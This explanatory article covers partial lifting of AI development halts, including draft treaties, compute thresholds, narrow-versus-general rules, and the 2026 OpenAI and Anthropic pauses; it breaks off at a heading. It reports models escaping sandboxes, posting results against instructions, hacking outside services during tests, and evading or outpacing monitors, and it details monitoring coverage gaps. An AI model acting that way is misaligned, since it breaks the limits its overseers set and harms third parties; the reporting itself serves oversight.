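# Selective and partial resumption of AI development after a halt

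## What does it mean to lift a halt on AI in part?

A halt on artificial intelligence (AI) is a voluntary or binding stop to some or all work on advanced AI. A company can impose one on itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with parts of their work in 2026, and states could impose one on everybody by treaty. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most of these drafts, the restrictions would eventually end.

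Partial resumption means lifting a halt on AI development for some systems, developers, stages of work or capabilities while keeping it in place for the rest. For example, a government might let medical firms train diagnostic software again but keep its ban on larger chatbots.

Halts mostly target frontier models, which are general AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, while a specialised system does one. This is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose".

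### How a developer makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or "weight". Engineers feed the network data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model in this way. It takes thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

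In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from very large collections of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets it tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone. A halt that covered only pre-training would therefore allow much of current progress to continue.

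Developers also test their models, partly to look for hazardous capabilities, which could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking. The results can go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system or training run is acceptably safe. However, the same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It also notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

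Running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. The first users tend to be the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this "internal deployment", expects the most advanced future systems to be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else has access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, because a company can use its best system to speed up research on the next one. Public release comes last, either through a service the company controls or as "open weights", a file that anyone can download and the developer can never recall.

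In practice, the order is not strict. A company may use a model internally while still improving it, or do more reinforcement learning on a model it has already released.

### Where a halt can fall

A halt can apply to any of these stages. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue for a global halt that could cover pre-training, post-training and deployment together. They picture the system for imposing a halt as an "off switch" with levels, so that governments could choose which activities to stop and for how long.

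Two narrower designs recur. A training limit bans or caps the training of new or stronger models, whether or not existing ones stay in use. A deployment freeze stops the release or use of models, whether or not training continues. A training limit alone leaves existing models available to customers, including those who misuse them. If only public release is frozen, a company can keep strengthening its model and using it internally, where outsiders see little. Existing law already struggles to cover internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" so unclear that a system used daily inside a company may escape the rules entirely.

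Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out a training limit in full. Their draft, also from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It relies on compute thresholds. A compute threshold is a legal line drawn at an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce such agreements, describe it as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. The draft by Scher and colleagues has several such lines:

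| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Sense of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, reach the line in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only | The same sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the top of the band |
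| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned | A tenth of the limit for new models |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they limited the computation used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. On the historical trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the 10²⁴ threshold two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computation today. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models over time, which is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

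### Four ways to lift a halt in part

**By kind of system.** The authorities let developers build some types of AI and not others. They might allow narrow systems, which are built for one domain or task, such as predicting protein structures, or non-agentic systems, which answer or predict but do not pursue goals by acting in the world. In an example from Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and these could exceed the 10²⁴ limit under its oversight. Which systems qualify depends largely on who classifies them. The *International AI Safety Report* counts models that predict the structures of diverse biological molecules as general-purpose, since developers can adapt them to many other tasks.

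A halt can be lifted for selected developers and kept in force for everyone else. The exempt developers could be companies that hold a licence, perhaps in return for a convincing safety case, or a single project that several states run together. Finke considers the joint project and assumes that all other developers would remain under the original limits while it went ahead.

**By stage of work.** After a complete stop, states could allow inference again but keep large training runs banned. The draft by Scher and colleagues would create the same situation, with existing models in use and new large ones prohibited. Inspectors would then have to determine whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. This approach also assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues concede that governments must control inference as well once a developer has trained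 a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference.

A halt could be lifted **by capability**, with general models returning without their most hazardous capabilities. Finke sketches a rule of this type as an alternative to compute limits. It might forbid systems that can copy themselves autonomously, do a large fraction of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level of skill, and allow everything below those thresholds. Finke also notes that no one has yet defined capability thresholds that hold up against people trying to evade them, and that states may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

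These approaches can be combined. The MIRI draft already allows one stage of work (inference) and some kinds of system (the medical and automotive exceptions), and it adds a check on capability, since the technical body can suspend an approved training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. A more cautious version might permit large medical models only inside a joint international project, so that each restriction covers some of what the others miss.

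### Loosening a restriction and ending it

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions from termination conditions, which proposals tend to conflate. A relaxation condition is a stated condition that, once met, loosens a restriction without necessarily ending it. For example, the compute threshold might rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP if the parties agree that some safety problem is solved. A termination condition ends the agreement permanently. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation because a high enough threshold no longer restricts anyone.

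Loosening a halt is considerably different in practice from ending it, though on paper the difference is one of degree. After a loosening, the inspectors, chip registers and legal authority remain, so the parties can tighten the rule again if a model behaves unexpectedly. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately, for thirty days, where waiting would pose a security risk. After termination, governments would first have to rebuild the inspectorate, the registers and the legal authority, presumably in a hurry and with less trust than before.

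How a halt ends also matters because the halt may create an overhang, which is unused computing power or know-how that builds up and allows a sudden jump when the halt ends. Finke describes a similar problem: developers who are confident that a time-limited agreement will lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that broke their draft agreement could move quickly because the draft leaves existing chips in place, whereas rebuilding after chips and factories were dismantled might take a decade or more. That speed shortens the response window, the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Loosening a halt gradually could release an overhang in small steps, but it could also give a would-be violator more chips in operation and more practised staff.

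### The case for partial lifting and the case against

One argument for lifting a halt in part is that broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI, as Finke points out. Even Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, list the slower arrival of those benefits among its drawbacks. Such losses also reduce support for a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that verification good enough to let permitted work continue would raise the political will to adopt an agreement at all. A second argument is that if a halt is to last until researchers know how to make advanced AI safe, stopping their experiments would prolong it. An exception for safety evaluations is one way to avoid that. Researchers disagree about how much work this second argument justifies allowing. Some hope to hand much of the work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) to AI systems themselves, which would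 require quite capable models. Scher and colleagues regard that plan as an irresponsible gamble.

A complete halt, however, has the advantage of a clear line. A facility without power cannot train anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. Once some work is allowed, inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation on the same machines, which Barnett and Scher think may be difficult. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps because they avoid disputes over interpretation, but exceptions for "medical technology" or "safety evaluation" invite such disputes, and a developer with a stalled project has an incentive to describe it in whichever terms the rules allow. This could lead to exemption creep, in which an exception grows until it weakens or nullifies the ban.

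### How much the proposals say about loosening

Neither argument has been tested much in the design of actual rules, because most proposals for a halt describe the restrictions in far more detail than how to loosen them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred separate policies, and sort their enforcement measures into 34 types, including tamper-proof cameras, satellite surveillance and monitoring of researchers' employment. Their comparison covers only enforcement, so it cannot by itself show that the proposals neglect how to lift restrictions. The MIRI texts are better evidence of this. The draft agreement has fifteen articles and specifies the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster down to the individual chip, but its conditions for lifting restrictions take up one short paragraph outside the articles. These conditions "may include" a years-long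 record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. The articles specify who can change a threshold, with a veto for both Washington and Beijing, and provide for tests of newly trained models to inform the decision, but they do not name a test result that would justify raising the threshold.

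Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions but leave how development would proceed after a halt largely "to the future", because they see winning time as the first hurdle. That order is defensible for people who think the danger is near, but less satisfactory for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty, which will want to know what it would take to get some of its AI industry back. Finke reports that some observers already see the lack of agreement on this point as a barrier to any treaty.

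## How did OpenAI and Anthropic resume after their pauses of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each stopped part of their work, mostly after their models had acted outside the bounds of a test or task. Each restarted most of it within days or weeks, and had to work out in practice details of resumption that the draft treaties leave vague. These halts were voluntary and far smaller than any in the draft treaties, and most of each company's other business continued. Each company also set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them, so the cases are better evidence that partial resumption is feasible than that it is safe.

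### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's earliest pause involved a single model, a general-purpose system built to work by itself for very long periods. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. Staff were using the model on a limited basis, under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which it ran. In one instance, it published results on a public website after being told to post them only inside the company.

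OpenAI withdrew internal access to this model. The company mentions no wider stop, so its other work presumably continued. It later restored limited internal use under several new conditions. Engineers built new tests from the failures they had seen and trained the model further, partly because it tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session. Earlier controls had judged each action by itself, which fails when a series of acceptable-looking steps adds up to something nobody would approve. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the employee using the model. That employee, who wants the work done, can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

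OpenAI does not say how long the model was out of use, only that it had been back for several weeks by 20 July. The company tested the safeguards itself by re-running a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence, since the set was small and, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The company has reported no serious circumvention since the model's return.

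OpenAI has also continued to adjust the safeguards. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned the system to interrupt users less, without weakening it. That may well be sensible, because people learn to ignore a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. But it means OpenAI began relaxing a condition of resumption within weeks, and outsiders could not see by how much.

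### The August pause in reinforcement learning

In July, AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. In hindsight, OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations too soon. According to its technical account, they restarted after repairs that began on 5 July, days before the attack of 11 to 13 July.

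After the attack, OpenAI halted inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run as well. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune.

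Around the time of the attack, OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place, and that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

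OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, which it says it did "fairly quickly". Staff then reviewed the remaining workloads (individual computing jobs) one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to the new environments, which fits the argument that a halt should not delay the research needed to end it. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting.

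The new conditions concerned security, monitoring and alignment. Jobs that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that one compromised job could not by itself open a path to the internet. Monitoring had missed some training and inference with tools. It now had to cover every use of Astra with tools, and all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

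Under this system, automated detectors continuously screen a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. This overhead gives any developer an ongoing reason to monitor less once attention has moved elsewhere.

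OpenAI kept its largest run paused longer than the rest. It wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" but did not specify how much. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.

OpenAI itself decided that the conditions were met. Two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, had examined the Hugging Face attack, but the terms of their review soon drew criticism. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), dated 9 September, cites reporting by *The New York Times* that the company had dictated those terms and released data from only one week of the agents' operation. Even an audit with full access would have explained only what went wrong in July, not whether the August safeguards were adequate.

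### The September pause and training without the internet

Those safeguards partly failed on 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted. During training, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises OpenAI's own account, which gives the date as 20 September. That date fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October. A syndicated NDTV report gives 2 September, probably because a digit was dropped.

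NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the most serious category, the August rules called for a pause within 30 minutes unless staff could rule out a real problem.

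OpenAI then paused certain training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, so weaker models and work without tools could continue. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months and cites reports that OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

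In August, OpenAI had cleared jobs one by one. This time, the company said, reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models both resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It added that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

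The main new condition was that frontier training now takes place without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents can still use browsers, code and other tools, but inside a closed system stocked with saved web pages, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". Agents need authorisation to communicate with each other. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. The restriction is to last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company has not described those safeguards. Finke would call this a relaxation condition, though it lacks a test for when it has been met.

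The condition also depends on the stage of work. According to IT之家, once a model moves into internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's message channels, code and infrastructure. At that stage, the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. A model trained offline can therefore go online without any public release, once OpenAI decides that it has moved from training to use.

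OpenAI has since also dealt with the failure to stop the run. Under a system called Control Room, every research job must register centrally, and the system checks that a job is still authorised each time it requests model output. When someone withdraws the authorisation, output ends within 35 seconds, even if the job does not respond to the stop order. Jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has been used. The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop, and much of the delay in September came before that order.

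### Anthropic's training environments and cyber evaluations

In mid-August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its own work, and some of that work may still have been on hold when it made the mid-August claim.

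One of these stops came before the summer's incidents. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments (tasks paired with scoring methods) faster than it could vet them, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. Training on this text could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

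In April Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Training on existing environments could presumably continue. The company flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each of these had to be fixed and recertified before another training run could use it. Anthropic's own staff did the certifying, and the company concedes that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

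During the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This is the clearest example at either company of managers deciding in advance what had to happen before work resumed, although Anthropic has not published the criteria.

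The later pauses followed break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had run such evaluations since February 2025, mostly in offline environments. In several cases an outside partner's environment was online by mistake, and the models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It stopped external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for those models. Customers kept access to released models, and other training continued.

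The internal evaluations had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic had added a classifier, an automated detector that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. External evaluations restarted once testing partners had these rules to follow:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
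- The partner first has the model search the sandbox for weaknesses, under close human supervision.
- Each prompt states which systems the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches the run in real time, and the evaluator ends it if the model goes beyond those limits.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will first try to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic does not say when it stopped or restarted the external evaluations, but it says the changes came within "the past month", so the episode probably lasted a few weeks.

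The pause in reinforcement learning also lasted several weeks. Most of this training then resumed with a similar classifier, which engineers had modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others had to wait for a newer version of the classifier.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compares Anthropic's disclosure with OpenAI's and notes that Anthropic was also repeating its call for pacing across the industry. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judges Anthropic's training pause to be the smaller of the two. It also criticises part of the evidence for resuming. Anthropic had reported that no model in its internal tests compromised systems outside the sandbox, but this does not rule out that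 some tried.

Later evidence also suggests that the pause was small. METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's research, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists training runs for unreleased models that finished in July, in August to September and in September to October, so frontier training evidently continued outside the paused environments. METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because that estimate covers a whole year, it could easily miss a delay of a few weeks, but it does suggest that the pause did little to slow the company overall.

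Anthropic was still investigating when it resumed. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Before publishing, it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. The same post described a simulation of the worst incident. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

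Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning would have led it to treat the target as a simulation. Anthropic's resumption therefore relies heavily on the live monitors and on keeping the tests offline.

METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It does not appear to have published its findings yet; the November report covered a different subject.

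### The review by METR and Redwood Research

Only one outside review directly examined safeguards on which a resumption depended. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to study how it monitored its own agents. This was a pilot of "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company. Both researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

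The researchers published their results on 22 October. They had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also notes. The review assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the flaws it found do not prove that the October safeguards are weak, and the review cannot count as outside approval of the decision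 to resume on 1 October.

OpenAI also kept considerable control over publication. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Anthropic's redactions also restricted METR's November report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented. Outsiders still cannot tell whether either company met its own conditions, though some secrecy is reasonable because a list of working exploits would help attackers.

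### What has happened to the remaining limits

Each company kept some restrictions after resuming. By early December 2026 the public record on them was uneven:

| Remaining limit | What would loosen it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model in limited, monitored internal use | OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI had tuned the monitoring to interrupt less (20 July) |
| OpenAI's frontier training off the live internet | Safeguards that "justify broader internet access" | Kept (18 November) |
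| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations offline by default | Reliable detection of runs that leave their scope | No known change since 31 August |
| Some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments paused | Manual review or a newer classifier | No known update since 31 August |

Anthropic has meanwhile added a restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had slowed the development of new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, published after the company's stock-market listing late in the year. A six-week delay applies until January, when Anthropic will assess its progress and extend the delay if it is dissatisfied. Amodei said the decision was unrelated to any incident. He also announced that more than 100 employees would join the several dozen who had already moved to safety-related work.

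So far the larger changes have tightened the limits, which is some evidence that a partial lifting need not quickly become a full one. However, OpenAI tightened its rules only after failures, one within days of a restart and another within about three weeks. The offline rule had lasted seven weeks when OpenAI reaffirmed it, too short a time to test whether it would survive a rival's lead or a costly product delay.

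OpenAI's offline rule stays in force until the company lifts it, whereas Anthropic's delay ends in January unless the company extends it. Neither company has named a measurement that would determine whether to end its restriction, but Anthropic has at least given a date by which outsiders can expect a decision.

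## Could narrow AI systems be allowed while general ones stay halted?

OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed work on general models under new controls. A government could instead keep general models halted and let developers train narrow systems again, such as software that reads X-rays or forecasts the weather. It would have little reason to include a weather model in a halt meant to prevent superintelligence. However, it would need a rule that separates narrow systems from general ones, preferably one it can apply before a developer finishes training the system.

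The European Union already distinguishes general AI models from others, though for a milder purpose than a halt. Its AI Act gives companies that sell "general-purpose" models extra duties, such as documenting how they trained them. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains which models count as general. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Misclassifying a model can therefore lead to a large fine in Europe, but under a halt it could allow a developer to train a system the halt was meant to prevent.

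### Five ways to draw the line

Training compute is the easiest criterion to apply, because a developer can estimate it in advance and inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they run. The European Commission uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (adjustable values, mostly weights) on a large amount of data. But compute is only a weak indicator of how general a model is. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy", and its own examples of narrow models include systems for playing chess, predicting the weather and sharpening images, each trained with ten times that amount.

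The threshold is also hard to choose. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft of the guidelines set it at 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold to 10²³ because the models below that level in its reference list came from academic groups and nonprofits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This reason is based on who builds small models and has no bearing on how general they are.

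A rule could instead classify models by their training data. A model trained only on protein sequences will not learn to draft contracts. The European Commission applies a related test to outputs, under which a general model should normally be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

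Training data is a weaker guide to whether a system is narrow when its task involves language. A speech transcription system learns from a great deal of language but may only be able to transcribe. A developer could also add general text to a medical dataset and argue that the model needs it to understand doctors' notes. Inspectors would have to examine the data to determine how much of the text the task needs.

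A third possibility is to rely on intended use, as the EU does for a separate class of "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring and policing. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that a system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is high-risk, and that the provider must assess this purpose before putting the system on the market. The draft treats linked systems as one system when they jointly influence a decision, so that a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

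Defining narrow systems by their intended purpose works reasonably well for products, because a regulator can check how a company sells and describes them. It works much less well for limits on training, because a developer could build a general model for "customer service in banking", and the same weights would serve any other purpose once somebody stole or sold them.

Testing a model's range of abilities comes closest to measuring generality. The European Commission lets the result override its numerical criterion. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a few tasks, and a smaller model can be general-purpose if its range is unusually wide. The Commission decided it could not list the abilities that make a model general because they vary too much, so the test has no set passing score.

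The larger problem for a halt is timing. European regulators mainly need to classify a model before it goes on sale, but under a limit on training, testing the finished model is too late because the developer already has it. Testing partly trained versions would give earlier warning, although tests can miss abilities.

Finally, officials could publish a list of approved applications instead of defining generality. Companies would know what they may build, and officials could start with uses that nearly everyone wants. But the list would not restrict the kind of model behind each application, so a general model that also reads scans could qualify as medical technology. Every industry left off the list would also have a reason to lobby for a place on it.

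No single criterion is adequate for a halt, but the criteria fail in different ways, so a rule could combine them. It might leave very small training runs unrestricted, require larger ones to have an approved purpose, and have inspectors check their data and test the models during training.

### What Scher and colleagues would permit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several of these criteria. Its compute thresholds, including a monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, apply to both narrow and general systems. Narrow systems can get special treatment only through exceptions, which the coalition's technical body may grant and the United States or China may veto.

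An exception can allow runs above the upper limit, and it can also create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. The presumption matters more to ordinary developers, who would otherwise have to persuade both American and Chinese inspectors each time. The draft gives examples such as self-driving vehicles, but an exception can cover any other activity that the technical body's director-general considers safe. The draft does not define "narrow", so much would depend on the director-general's judgement.

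Inspectors would at least have good evidence. For any run in the monitored band, the developer must hand over the training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data. The technical body can refuse the run if the developer withholds data, and can ask for copies of the model during training. If a company claimed to be training a cancer-detection model but used general web text, inspectors would have reason to doubt the claim.

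Scher and colleagues propose separate rules for research. They would restrict work that makes general-purpose systems substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific applications would be "permitted and encouraged", provided it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". Their examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

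That condition may be difficult to apply, since a method invented for one task can prove useful for many. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. Under their draft, a reviewer in 2017 might well have approved the work as an improvement to translation software.

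The draft has two partial safeguards against this. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, which would delay the use of a new method in larger models. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Researchers would still know about any discovery, however, and somebody could use it in secret or after the agreement ended.

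Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these as open weights, so governments could not realistically prevent people from running them. The draft therefore sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on training them further.

This cap affects narrow systems because adapting a general model is often a cheap way to make one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴, or ten times the draft's cap. The EU rule can be looser because it decides only who must do the paperwork. Even the draft's stricter cap would allow a fair amount of specialisation, and the specialised model would still have most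 of the general model's abilities.

Barnett and Scher define their halt as a moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think might take decades. Narrow systems well away from the frontier would fall outside such a halt from the start. As understanding improved, the same standard could justify permitting broader systems, one class at a time. They still list how much computation governments must monitor after a halt begins as an open research question, so this standard does not yet set a boundary between permitted and halted systems.

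### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has proposed a line that depends far more on a system's characteristics than on its application. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He finds the common definition of AGI as "human-level AI" too vague, because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

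Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality and high intelligence. It argues that developers should not build systems with all three properties until they can guarantee that those systems are secure. Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI", and in the essay's *Engineering the future* he argues that people should keep building many other forms of AI, along with institutions to manage them.

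The scheme improves on a simple division into narrow and general systems by explaining why a very capable system can be acceptable. A chess program far better than any human has little generality and can act only on a chessboard. The scheme also permits more than a rule allowing only narrow systems would. If the danger lies in the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, a highly intelligent general system without autonomy would be permitted, at least in principle.

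As a legal rule, though, it would need measurements, because all three properties are matters of degree and someone must decide how much autonomy is "high". Autonomy is also fairly easy to add later, by connecting a model to software that lets it carry out its own suggestions. The four measures Aguirre proposes in Keep The Future Human include tracking and verifying computing power, so he does not rely on the three properties alone.

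### A protein predictor, a driving system and a coding model

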